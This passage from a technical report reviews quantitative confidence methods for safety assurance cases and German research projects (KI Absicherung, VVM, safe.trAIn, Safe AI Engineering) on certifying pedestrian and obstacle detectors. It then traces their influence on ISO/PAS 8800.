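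*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a Dempster-Shafer method that uses similar ratings. For each item of evidence, the expert picks a decision, from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and a confidence in that decision, both on five-point scales. One simple way to convert these ratings into masses is to commit an amount equal to the confidence and use the decision to split it between true and false. A confidence of 0.8 and a decision of 0.9 would give 0.72 for true, 0.08 for false and 0.2 uncommitted.

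Valeo first tried the procedure in late 2021 on a simplified argument about robustness to two kinds of disturbance, each tested on two datasets. With the masses from the table above, two independent datasets would give a belief of 0.94 for each disturbance. The detector has to withstand both, so if these two beliefs are independent, the belief in the top goal is 0.94 · 0.94 = 0.88. If the second dataset adds nothing to the first, the belief for each disturbance is only 0.8, and the belief in the top goal is 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64.

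The way the claims relate to each other can matter more than the ratings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate several results for three supporting claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relation between the three claims | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| all must be true, nothing known about how their doubts are related | at least 0.55 |
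| all must be true, independent | 0.61 |
| each supports the main claim, complete overlap | 0.90 |
| each supports the main claim, independent | 0.997 |

In the project's last six months, Valeo applied its procedure to the evidence workstream on brittleness. It assessed two networks, presumably the ordinary one and the one trained with AugMix, against two kinds of corruption at three severities each. This time the ratings drew on the robustness test results. Nagel mentions a clear final assessment but does not give the masses or the verdicts, or explain how the team treated the dependence between the six results for each network.

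### A proof with a missing premise

All these calculations start from a finished diagram and assume it contains every claim the conclusion needs. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, by Cheng, Schuster and Burton, shows that even a very small argument can easily lack a necessary claim. The Bavarian economics ministry funded the work as part of its support for Fraunhofer IKS. The paper did not come out of KI Absicherung and does not respond to Valeo, but its criticism applies to procedures like Valeo's.

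It starts from the problem that a predicted box with a higher intersection over union (IoU) can be less safe than one with a lower IoU. Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the planning software treats everything outside the predicted box as free road and keeps no extra distance. A predicted box that covers only the left 30 pixels of the correct box's width has an IoU of 0.75 and passes the usual threshold of 0.5, but the car may hit the uncovered side of the person. A predicted box of 80 by 120 pixels that contains the whole pedestrian has an IoU of 0.42 and fails the threshold, but a car that stays outside it cannot hit them.

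The researchers therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box completely contains the labelled one. This rule reflects the danger better than IoU does, but it cannot be the only requirement, since a box around the whole image would always satisfy it.

To meet the rule without retraining the network, they enlarge its boxes. For each box in the training data that does not cover its label, they measure how much wider and taller it would have to be to do so. In their example, the largest factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. While the car is driving, a small program that runs after the network enlarges every box by these factors.

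The enlargement makes a person 50 cm wide appear 95 cm wide, so the car may brake for someone who is safely on the pavement. It would also lower a perfect box's IoU to 0.44, which counts as a miss at the usual threshold. It doesn't help when the network fails to detect a pedestrian at all, because there is no box to enlarge.

Cheng, Schuster and Burton first drew a GSN argument for this measure with two supporting claims, E1 and E2. Then they translated it into logic and tried to derive the goal:

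| | Content |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | Everywhere in the ODD, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian. |
| E1 | The training data represent the ODD faithfully. |
| E2 | In the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label. |
| E3 (added) | In the training data, the label always covers the actual pedestrian. |
| E4 (added) | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. |

E1 and E2 alone don't prove the goal, which is about people, because E2 is about labels. If an annotator left a pedestrian's outstretched arm outside the label, the enlarged box could cover the label and miss the arm. A theorem prover accepts the proof once E3 and the mathematical rule E4 are added.

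Even if experts are completely certain of E1 and E2, the goal does not follow without E3, but someone who applies Dempster's rule to the original diagram might conclude that the goal is also 100 percent certain. Cheng, Schuster and Burton conclude that a combined confidence figure can only count as an upper bound. If the experts were only 70 percent sure of the labels, the argument could not justify more than 70 percent confidence in the goal, however good the other evidence was. This would be true even if the enlarged boxes did cover everyone.

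For KI Absicherung, E3 was a practical problem, because its suppliers had delivered images with faulty labels. A theorem prover can find this missing premise about labels, but it cannot determine whether E1, the premise about the data, is true. To keep the example simple, the researchers interpret E1 to mean that whatever holds for all training images also holds for every image in the ODD. They call this condition extremely strong, and no real dataset is likely to meet it. An image outside the training set may, for example, show a pedestrian whose box needs a factor of 2.0.

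### Are the numbers worth calculating?

The most thorough criticism of such figures is older than the project. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques for NASA and found that nine of them give implausible results in some cases.

In one case, a Dempster-Shafer technique gave a confidence of 0.80 that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the good evidence for one hazard with strong evidence that the engineers had not eliminated it. The confidence fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed the bad. When they counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the confidence dropped to 0.08. A similar calculation for a pedestrian detector could depend on whether the engineers list rain,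 drizzle and spray as three scenarios or one.

A technique based on Bayesian networks had the opposite problem, in that its result hardly changed with its inputs. When the confidence that the list of hazards was complete was lowered from 85 to 0.1 percent, the confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89 to 86 percent. Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the techniques gives figures reliable enough to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

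Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should check the logic of an argument and resolve objections to it before calculating anything. An argument with strong evidence of an unresolved hazard would then never reach the calculation. They also consider Dempster-Shafer theory a poor fit for the inner steps of an argument, because it mixes the soundness of the reasoning with its strength.

They still see two uses for numbers. The first is to expose disagreements that people can miss when they use only words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for instance, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. If one engineer rates a noise test at 0.9 and another at 0.5, they have a reason to talk and may find that only one of them trusts the images.

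The second use is to guide effort. Bloomfield and Rushby model a software test in which the "oracle", the standard for deciding whether a result is correct, may be wrong. With probabilities they admit they made up, a faulty program passes 33 percent of the time. Requiring a specification that is easy to test makes the oracle more reliable and lowers this to 13 percent. Even with invented probabilities, the model shows where improvement would help most. In tests of a pedestrian detector, the labels are the oracle, so a similar model might have drawn attention to E3.

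This is a good reason to use numbers to compare arguments and find weak points, but a weaker reason to trust the final figure, which depends on reviewers first noticing any missing premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to advanced AI systems, likewise suggests that the method can give useful comparisons even if it cannot give an absolute figure.

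### Confidence in learned perception since the project

Safe AI Engineering, a successor project, funded a more detailed method. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Gauerhof, every element of a GSN argument has three values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They play the same role as the three Dempster-Shafer masses. The method is based on subjective logic, which can derive the values from test results. For r successes and s failures,

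belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives an example of a network that finds 470 construction signs and misses 10, a recall of 98 percent. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.004. If the network found 47 signs and missed one, the recall would be the same but the uncertainty would be 0.04. The formula accounts only for the number of signs, so Fraunhofer IKS also considers hidden influences from the model, the data and the environment.

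Subjective logic also gives a lower combined belief for the earlier example, 0.86 instead of the 0.94 from Dempster's rule. A belief of 0.8 with no disbelief corresponds to 8 successes, and 0.7 to about 4.7, so the combined belief is based on 12.7 successes. Both calculations assume independent evidence, so the choice of theory alone more than doubles the remaining doubt, from 0.06 to 0.14.

The method also requires engineers to justify each step from evidence to claim with a separate rating. In a small worked example, Herd and colleagues assume a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 for each step when its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence, the belief in the top goal is only 0.86. With more realistic evidence, it is 0.74, with a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. When rating each step, reviewers can ask whether a premise such as E3 is missing, but a reviewer who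 does not notice the gap may still rate the step at 0.95.

Herd and colleagues note that several metrics often rely on the same dataset or model, which violates the assumption that the metrics are independent. They suggest averaging dependent items instead of adding them up, but leave a systematic treatment to future work.

Few engineers use such methods so far. In a survey of 19 practitioners, no more than two named Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory as a way to gain confidence in an assurance case. The extra effort is one of the main obstacles. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying a Bayesian method to an argument with about 350 elements would take 14 hours, and a Dempster-Shafer method 26. They assume five minutes per judgement about evidence, a figure they chose by intuition. Checking whether the noise in a robustness test resembles that of a real camera would probably take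 longer.

How much confidence is enough depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the overall risk as

R = p · R₁ + (1 − p) · R₂,

where p is the confidence in the argument, R₁ the risk if it is right and R₂ the risk if it is wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that a car causes 10⁻⁸ dangerous events per hour, but the rate would be 10⁻⁵ if the argument were wrong. At 99 percent confidence the overall risk is about 1.1 · 10⁻⁷, eleven times the stated rate, and even at 99.9 percent it is twice that rate. Experts who rate evidence on a five-point scale cannot reliably distinguish 99 percent from 99.9.

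## Sister projects and successors in cars and trains

KI Absicherung's argument applied to a detector as it was when testing finished. In production, parts of the system would soon change. If the supplier discontinued the camera and the new model had a slightly wider lens, for example, the engineers would retrain the network on the new images, and every test report in the assurance case would then describe the old network.

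KI Delta Learning, a sister project, studied how to adapt trained networks to new sensors, places or conditions. Adaptation reduces the need for new training data more than it reduces the need for new safety evidence. It can alter how a network responds to any image, so a network adapted to a new lens may become worse at detecting people in the rain. The team therefore has to repeat every test whose result the adaptation could have changed.

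KI Wissen built existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics and traffic rules, into neural networks. A safety argument can rely more on physics than on traffic rules, because people break the rules. At 25 frames per second, a detection that moves 10 m between consecutive frames would be travelling at 900 km/h, so software can safely reject it as a single moving pedestrian. But a network trained on the rule that pedestrians use crossings may be slower to detect someone who runs out between two crossings.

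The third sister project, KI Data Tooling, dealt with producing and managing training data. It would contribute to a safety argument mostly through traceability. If a supplier admits to faulty labels in one batch of images, the manufacturer needs to know which versions of the network were trained on that batch.

### VVM: a whole car in city traffic

These projects dealt with learned components. VVM ("Verification and Validation Methods", also called VV-Methoden) studied how a manufacturer could show that a whole driverless car is safe enough for city streets. Bosch and BMW coordinated the project, which began in July 2019, the same month as KI Absicherung. The partners presented their results in November 2023, and the project ended that December.

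VVM continued the work of PEGASUS, which had established scenario-based testing. A scenario here is a type of situation with a range for each quantity, such as a pedestrian approaching a crossing at 0.5 to 3 m/s. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes a minimal set of "core scenarios" that do not overlap and together represent the ODD. Engineers use the same set to analyse hazards, design the car's behaviour and test it. They also compare the set with real traffic to check that every situation fits one of the scenarios.

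That check has the same limits as counting missed pedestrians. If 3,000 independently sampled traffic situations all fit the set, up to 0.1 percent of all situations could still lie outside it, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a car in a city would regularly meet situations outside the set.

The argument compares what society and the law require of the car, what the engineers specified, and what the car does on the road. For example, the law may require the car to give way to anyone who clearly wants to cross, while the specification covers only people within a metre of the kerb. The car may fail to meet even the specification when the sun is low. Each difference is a risk. In a procedure called the Risk Management Core, engineers estimate these risks, compare them with what is acceptable, and add safety measures until the estimate is low enough.

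VVM's partners drew the argument in GSN, including possible objections and the replies to them. They had planned some work on its structure, but not a project-wide argument in this form. According to *VVM*, the final report of three Fraunhofer institutes by Nuffer, Rauschenbach and colleagues, the partners recognised the need for one in the second half of 2020. One of the institutes took over the coordination and gave up much of its planned work on cars that assess risk while driving.

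The project also collected traffic data and worked out how to specify tests. Fraunhofer researchers put infrared cameras at three sites in Dresden and recorded 1,691 usable hours of video, from which software calculated the paths and speeds of road users. For tests of the whole car, the partners used a simple measure of how critical a braking manoeuvre is:

criticality = deceleration needed to avoid the collision / maximum possible deceleration.

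At 50 km/h, a car that starts braking 24 m from a pedestrian needs to decelerate at about 4 m/s² to stop in time. If the road allows 8 m/s², the ratio of required to available braking is 0.5. If the car starts braking only 13 m away, the ratio is 0.93. The ratio rises with a late reaction whatever the cause, so it would also work for an end-to-end system with no separate pedestrian detector.

### Where the two arguments could have met

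Nuffer and colleagues worked through an example that comes close to the problem KI Absicherung addressed. They start from the event "the vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian at a crossing" and ask what could cause it. One cause is that the car did not detect the pedestrian, or detected them incorrectly. This may happen because the camera image is disturbed, which in their example requires both a degraded lens and glare.

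The diagram, a fault tree, can also include weaknesses, such as a neural network that recognises only patterns that appeared often enough in its training data. A second analysis runs in the opposite direction, from causes to consequences. It shows, for instance, that an object wrongly detected in the lane could make the car brake for no reason or swerve into oncoming traffic.

Software can calculate the probability of the event at the top from the probability of each cause. Suppose the lens is degraded in 1 percent of encounters with pedestrians and there is glare in 2 percent. If these are independent, both occur in 0.02 percent of encounters. But on winter roads, salt spray and low sun often occur together. If the lens is degraded in 10 percent of the encounters with glare, both occur in 0.2 percent of all encounters, ten times as many.

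Engineers can often use a failure rate for hardware, such as five failures in a billion hours of operation, but a network's blind spot has no such rate. It is there from the first day, and the risk depends on how often the car meets someone the network misses because of it. Nuffer and colleagues began with rough order-of-magnitude estimates and hoped that the whole industry would collect better data over time.

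The event at the top of VVM's fault tree is essentially the unsafe control action at the centre of KI Absicherung's argument, so the two projects could have helped each other. KI Absicherung could have supplied the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian in a given scenario, and VVM the scenarios and their frequencies, which the detector's safety contract had to assume. They would first have had to agree on units, because a fault tree needs a probability per encounter and much of KI Absicherung's evidence was about frames, pixels or the effect of added noise.

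There is no public sign that anyone combined the two arguments in one safety case. Galbas and colleagues, writing two years after KI Absicherung ended, do not mention it, and they list the role of AI in the safety case among the remaining challenges. They argue that a learned component belongs in the argument in the same way as any other, but that the difficulty is making its performance metrics and safety methods comparable with the rest. VVM's argument therefore allows for evidence about the detector but does not include it.

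### safe.trAIn: people and obstacles on the track

Driverless metros have run for years on closed lines, but regional trains run through open country, where people, fallen trees or landslides may be on the track. safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, studied how to show that learned perception can safely monitor the track in place of a driver. Its two use cases were detecting people on the track and detecting objects large enough to endanger the passengers. Siemens and its rail company, Siemens Mobility, developed most of the safety case strategy. The 17 partners also included two Fraunhofer institutes that brought experience from KI Absicherung.

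Unlike KI Absicherung, safe.trAIn set a numerical target for the whole perception task. In the conference talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) explains that the system should be as good overall as a human driver. The team translated this into a failure rate of about 1 percent on the occasions when the system has to detect something. Zeller equates this rate with the miss rate.

A target per occasion makes sense because trains seldom need the function. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, according to Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß. Such a target is also far easier to test statistically than one for a car, because it takes 300 independent encounters without a miss instead of hundreds of millions of hours of driving. One train would need over 300 years to meet that many obstacles, so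 testers have to stage or simulate the encounters, and the result depends on how realistic those encounters are.

In *safe.trAIn*, the Fraunhofer institutes' final report, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues tested a development version of the person detector on real images from RailSem19, a public collection of railway scenes. The detector found 849 of 4,995 people, or 17 percent, and raised 69 false alarms. Taken literally, that is a failure rate of 83 percent against a target of 1 percent.

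The comparison is not quite fair, because many of the people were tiny in the image or far from the track, and a train does not have to brake for them. For their analysis, the researchers assumed that the detector should not miss anyone 36 pixels tall but could ignore people below 30 pixels, and they left the final decision to safety engineers. The overall figure does not separate the people who matter from the rest, so it cannot show how far the detector was from its target. But size does not explain all the misses, because in some images the detector found one person and missed another standing beside them.

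Weiß and colleagues also had a metric for this kind of expert inspection. It divides the hours analysts have spent looking for weaknesses by the hours they were expected to need, and it drops to zero as soon as they find an unacceptable weakness. The person detector scored zero. A score of 1 would have meant that the analysts spent the expected hours and found no unacceptable weakness, a result that depends as much on the analysts as on the detector.

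### Redundancy, reasons and monitors

No one expected a single detector to reach 1 percent. The train combines cameras with LiDAR, and learned detectors with conventional software. How it combines them matters a great deal. Suppose two detectors each find 90 percent of the people on the track and each raise a false alarm in 2 percent of images, independently of each other:

| Rule for reporting a person | Missed people | Images with a false alarm |
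|---|---|---|
| one detector is enough | 1% | 4% |
| both detectors must agree | 19% | 0.04% |

Reporting a person when either detector finds one would barely meet the target, and the train would repeatedly brake for false detections. safe.trAIn's fusion software therefore mixes the two rules. It also tracks objects over time and uses Dempster-Shafer theory to combine the detectors' uncertainty about whether an object exists and what it is. As in Valeo's use of the theory, the result is too optimistic if the sources share a weakness, as a camera and a LiDAR may in dense fog.

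Redundancy is one of the five "pillars" of the safety case. The others are a suitable development process, testing, monitoring during operation, and an understanding of why the system behaves as it does. The last of these is more prominent than in KI Absicherung. Zeller describes tests in which engineers show a network images of a concept and measure how much that concept influences its output. "Vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" received identical scores for the class "obstacle". The team concluded that the network was responding to a context common to both. That context could be the rails themselves. If so, the network might respond less to a person in an unusual setting.

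For monitoring, Fraunhofer IKS developed PROWL, which looks for objects that do not belong to the ODD. Developers first take five to ten example images of each expected kind of object. A large pretrained network turns the examples into one list of numbers per kind, called a prototype. While the train is running, the monitor compares the features f at each point of the camera image with every prototype p:

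similarity = f · p / (|f| |p|).

If no prototype is similar enough, the monitor marks the point as unknown and then groups such points into objects. On images from a test track in Berlin, PROWL marked a shopping trolley and a car on the rails as unknown. It also marked a human figure as unknown, although it should have recognized people. Weiß and colleagues explain that the test track used dummies, which often did not match prototypes made from real images.

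For a train, that mistake is harmless, since an unknown object on the track is also a reason to brake. PROWL has an advantage over Bosch's autoencoder in KI Absicherung because it points to a particular object instead of giving one score for the whole scene. But the report gives only example pictures as results for the test track. A safety case would need figures for how many obstacles the monitor misses and how often it stops the train for a signal box, which it also marked as unknown.

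### The landscape of AI safety concerns

The component part of the safety case started from the list of safety concerns that Bosch had begun and KI Absicherung had extended. Zeller's version has 22 entries, including new ones such as insufficient documentation and problems with the computer hardware. What KI Absicherung lacked was a fixed way to decide when a team had dealt with a concern. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* proposes one in four steps:

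1. Experts in AI, safety and railways select the concerns that apply.
2. They break each concern down into goals for the particular system.
3. For each goal they write a "verifiable requirement", a statement that is either true or false once the evidence is in.
4. Developers measure and improve the network until all the statements are true.

The worked example is a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. The train needs it to decide whether a person is in its path. These are some of the requirements:

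| Concern | Goal | Verifiable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| inaccurate labels | the labelling process is sound | annotators pass a test on the guidelines |
| inaccurate labels | the effect of wrong labels is known | two copies of the network, one trained on accurate labels and one on faulty ones, differ in score by at most a set amount |
| synthetic data | the network does equally well on real and artificial images | the two average scores differ by at most a set amount |
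| synthetic data | the network processes both kinds of image in a similar way | the patterns of activity inside the network differ by at most a set amount |
| lack of robustness | the network copes with the conditions in the ODD | its score stays above a limit for each condition, such as rain or sensor noise |

Annotators need a guideline even for a simple word like "track". One annotator may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed, and a network trained on both sets of labels learns a mixture of the two definitions.

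The requirements on synthetic data fill a gap left by Valeo's experiments in KI Absicherung. Comparing average scores on real and synthetic images is the obvious test, but the averages can match by coincidence, for example if the network does worse on real fog and better on real sunshine. Comparing the activity inside the network is a useful second check because it may show that the network treats synthetic images differently even when the scores agree. Both checks still need real images, which are scarce for cases such as a person lying on the track at night.

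The method allows a team to argue that a concern does not apply. For deliberate attacks, the researchers required a reviewed justification instead of a test, because they judged it very unlikely that anyone would design a pattern to mislead a train's camera. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the team has to check the justification again if the threat changes.

The method's weak point is that it doesn't specify what "a set amount" is. The limits in the example are all symbols without values, and the paper leaves them to a team of experts. Its stated aim, to demonstrate the "absence" of safety concerns, is also too strong, since a network that meets every limit may still be brittle in conditions that nobody listed. The researchers acknowledge that dealing with the concerns gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm, so even a complete table would not show that the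 train meets its 1 percent target.

### A safety case for the assessors

For the train as a whole, the partners followed the structure of EN 50129, the railway standard for safety cases, and added sections on AI. They had found no clear procedure for their use case in more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. One railway software standard, EN 50716, recommends against using AI. Below the system level, they drew GSN arguments for selected learned components, naming the track detector and the software that merges camera detections with LiDAR points. They did not name the person detector, whose weaknesses Weiß and colleagues had documented in most detail.

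In the GSN arguments, the partners assigned each metric to a goal and judged whether it could support that goal. Nobody had set thresholds, so they could judge this only qualitatively. A reviewer could see that the robustness test belonged under the robustness goal, but couldn't tell whether the network had passed.

The consortium included three of Germany's technical inspection companies, TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland, whereas KI Absicherung had no such partner. At the end of the project, the assessors received the GSN arguments, metric fact sheets and test reports, and their task was to assess the concept. Meller and colleagues state that a complete safety case was never the aim. An opinion on the concept can confirm that the method is a sensible way to prepare for approval, but it cannot establish that the detectors are good enough. The TÜV companies had also helped to review the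 standards behind the requirements, so an approval would require a more independent assessor.

safe.trAIn also had an answer to the problem of the discontinued camera. Its development process sends every change to a network or its data through the whole chain of tests, and software updates the affected parts of the safety case. Galbas and colleagues had called for something similar, because repeating all the work for every update would make an automated car too expensive. Automation keeps the documents consistent with the latest network. It can't decide whether an old assumption still holds, for example that the added noise resembles that of the new camera.

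### Safe AI Engineering: back to pedestrians

Safe AI Engineering is again about pedestrian detection for road vehicles. It runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with a budget of 34.5 million euros. According to Fraunhofer IKS, it has 24 partners and builds on KI Absicherung. Mercedes-Benz, which was not in the KI Absicherung consortium, is taking part. So are TÜV AI.Lab and the federal research institute for roads and transport, which are closer to testing and regulation than any of KI Absicherung's partners were.

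The partners plan to develop their method on one detection function and evaluate it in three use cases of increasing complexity. They want to close several gaps that the earlier projects left:

- The argument is to cover the whole life of the function, from planning to monitoring on the road and its place in the car as a whole.
- The partners want to connect test results with what an authority needs for approval.
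- They intend to combine ISO 26262, SOTIF and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 in one procedure.
- They use both real and synthetic data, and check the quality of the data against the standards.

Fraunhofer IKS shares responsibility for the formal side of the argument. Its researchers state safety requirements as contracts, as KI Absicherung did, but they also want to calculate how far a component fulfils its contract and how certain that is. They plan to do this for both the detector and the function that relies on it, which would address the missing link between KI Absicherung and VVM. Herd and colleagues have published one result of this work, a confidence method whose worked example uses assumed ratings instead of measurements from a detector.

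Fraunhofer IKS tests the complete function by connecting its driving software to simulators such as CARLA. Engineers can then see whether a missed detection leads to a collision or whether a later component catches it, which a test on single images cannot show. But CARLA simplifies what the sensors record, so a collision rate from it would be weak evidence of how well the detector recognizes people in real rain.

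By late 2026 the project was a little over halfway through and had published mainly aims and methods. Fraunhofer IKS's account of the project gives no detection rates, acceptance limits or completed safety argument for any of the three use cases.

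## How the results reached later standards

ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024, two and a half years after KI Absicherung ended. It addresses many of the same topics, and several people from the project and its member companies have linked their work to it.

Project members can influence a standard by submitting results to the committee, which may or may not use them. People who work on both the project and the standard can also carry ideas across without a formal submission. Similarity between a project's results and a standard is the weakest evidence of influence, because both may draw on an older source. Proving that a committee adopted a particular idea from the project would require drafts or minutes showing that a passage changed after the project contributed, and ISO committees do not normally publish those.

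### What the partners submitted

In June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced plans to pass the project's results to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee and to ASAM, an industry association that standardises data formats for vehicle development. By December, Gimm and Schicktanz had reported that the project's concept for an evidence-based safety argument had gone into the definition of ISO/PAS 8800. Nagel reports that the project used its results in exchanges with standards bodies, and that Valeo and other partners were helping to write ISO/PAS 8800.

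Two partners, Valeo and the DLR, report a contribution. Valeo's account is stronger evidence because its own staff took part. The DLR contributed only to the work package on unusual traffic situations, so Gimm and Schicktanz's statement about the committee is probably second-hand. Neither report names a submitted document or a clause that changed because of it.

DIN's *Road Vehicles* (2021), a project record of the German standards institute, gives 10 September 2021 as the start of work on ISO/PAS 8800, when KI Absicherung still had more than nine months to run. Six days later, Hüger listed the ISO proposal in his talk as work in progress. Much of the project's safety argument was still unfinished. The teams received the final safety requirements only in the second half of 2021 and filled in the robustness pattern in 2022. Early contributions to the committee could therefore have contained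 the project's approach, but hardly its finished results.

Gimm and Schicktanz name one other document that took up the concept, the mobility chapter in the second edition of DIN's *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*. This roadmap surveys which AI standards exist and which are still needed. DIN also lists KI Absicherung among the research projects that worked on needs identified in the first edition. The link between the project and the roadmap is credible, but the roadmap only recommends what others should standardise, and carmakers don't have to comply with it.

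### Who worked on both

Simon Burton is the best-documented personal link between the project and later standards. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023), he headed the ISO group developing a safety standard for AI in road vehicles. He had been director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch before moving to Fraunhofer IKS in September 2020, and both organisations were partners in KI Absicherung. Hüger's slides list him as first author of a forthcoming paper on evidence for the assurance case.

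This makes it very likely that the committee knew the project's ideas well. It is harder to say which of Burton's ideas came from the project, because he has also been a visiting professor since 2019 at the University of York, which has its own research group on safety cases for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 contains a causal model of functional insufficiencies, and Burton published a paper on such a model in 2022. The resemblance is good evidence that Burton influenced the document, but weaker evidence that the consortium did.

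Gimm and Schicktanz write that the results usually spread through personal contacts. Individual partners who already sat on a committee or worked in a related project mostly drove the cooperation, and the DLR expected them to keep introducing the project's concepts there.

In 2023, when ISO/PAS 8800 was still a draft, Abrecht and colleagues claimed that Bosch's safety concerns had inspired it. Bosch had published its list of concerns in 2020, independently of the consortium's extended version. If the claim is right, Bosch deserves at least as much credit as KI Absicherung.

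### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner and with less agreement than a full international standard. The 172-page document applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 for an AI system's malfunctions and extends SOTIF for the system's functional insufficiencies. It also covers uses outside SOTIF, such as an engine control unit that optimises its performance with AI.

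The introduction to the ISO document acknowledges that nobody can write detailed requirements that would make the residual risk acceptably low for every use of AI, because the uses are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. ISO therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, as KI Absicherung also did.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins, a safety researcher at York, applies the specification to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The work starts outside the network. Vehicle engineers use ISO 26262 to determine how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They combine this with the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the driving software needs, and arrive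 at three requirements:

- The network detects stop signs on the car's planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none, with a probability above 99 percent per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements are more testable than most in KI Absicherung's published examples, but they have a familiar weakness. Suppose the car passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss only one. If testers count all frames together, a detector meets the first requirement if it finds 95 percent of the signs in every frame where they appear and never finds the other 5 percent. The car would then miss 25 signs. The second requirement would allow a false stop sign every four seconds on average at 25 frames per second, so the rest of the car would have to filter out nearly all of them.

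When developers refine such requirements under ISO/PAS 8800, they must trace each one to a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. They must also justify why the refined requirements are reasonable. If the network does not fully meet the requirements, or meets them only for some of its possible inputs, the developers must tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. For instance, if a sign detector fails at dusk, those engineers might add a map of known stop signs.

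In the design phase, developers must also justify why the chosen type of AI can meet the requirements and argue that their measures are effective. They must identify differences between the computers used for development and the one in the car, and assess whether these could affect safety. For example, a compressed version of a network may produce slightly different outputs from the version the team tested.

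ISO's scheme gives datasets their own life cycle, which begins with a safety analysis of the dataset and continues through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. Once the car is on the road, the manufacturer collects field data and evaluates the risk. It may then need to retrain the network, revalidate it and have it reapproved before redeployment. It must also re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically, not only after an incident.

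### Concept by concept

The table pairs the project's main concepts with their nearest counterparts in ISO/PAS 8800. The last column gives each link a grade based on the best evidence for it.

| KI Absicherung | ISO/PAS 8800 | Other possible source | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| requirements derived from accidents with STPA | an annex with an STPA example | earlier use of STPA in car safety | similarity only |
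| safety contracts | no clause on contracts, but a duty to report the network's limits | contract-based design in ordinary software | similarity only |
| safety concerns | classes of root causes in a chain of cause and effect | SOTIF, Burton's research | shared people, and a claim by Bosch staff |
| accurateness, fidelity and representativity of data | safety analysis and requirements for datasets | research at York | similarity only |
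| four types of evidence | categories of evidence | Burton's research | reported submission and shared people |
| safety case patterns | an annex with an example argument | research at York, UL 4600 | reported submission of the general concept |
| run-time monitors | technical safety measures during operation | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | similarity only |

The project's results match the later standards most closely in how requirements connect accidents with weaknesses. In the project's final argument, each loss scenario was traced down from an accident and included a safety concern as a possible cause. ISO/PAS 8800 includes both approaches but lets developers trace a requirement to either an accident or a weakness. This is more practical, because some useful requirements come from a known weakness before anyone has worked out which accident it could cause. However, it also makes it easier to accumulate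 requirements whose importance for the car nobody has established.

The ISO/PAS 8800 requirement to report limits serves much of the purpose of a safety contract. KI Absicherung's example contract left heavily hidden pedestrians for the rest of the car to handle, and under ISO/PAS 8800 the detector's developers would have to report that gap. The specification has no separate clause on using contracts to connect parts of a safety argument, as the project did.

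ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262, SOTIF and more specific standards, whereas the project used it as the starting point for its requirements. The STPA annex in ISO/PAS 8800 does include part of a hazard analysis as an example. But STPA is much older than the project, and engineers had combined it with ISO 26262 by 2017, so the annex is poor evidence that the project influenced ISO/PAS 8800.

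Much of ISO/PAS 8800 has no counterpart in KI Absicherung. The project's argument described a detector at the end of testing, whereas the standard has a clause on operation and another on whether developers can trust the software tools they use to train a network. None of the project's twelve safety concerns covered differences between the development computer and the one in the car.

The project covered a single case in more detail. It published example targets for a pedestrian detector, and its partners ran robustness tests for three disturbances to fill in a pattern. ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general rather than particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the project's specific findings are hard to trace in it. For instance, Valeo's failed test of the autoencoder supports ISO's rule that developers must argue for the effectiveness of their measures, but a committee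 could have written that rule without knowing about the test.

### York, UL 4600 and ISO's own earlier work

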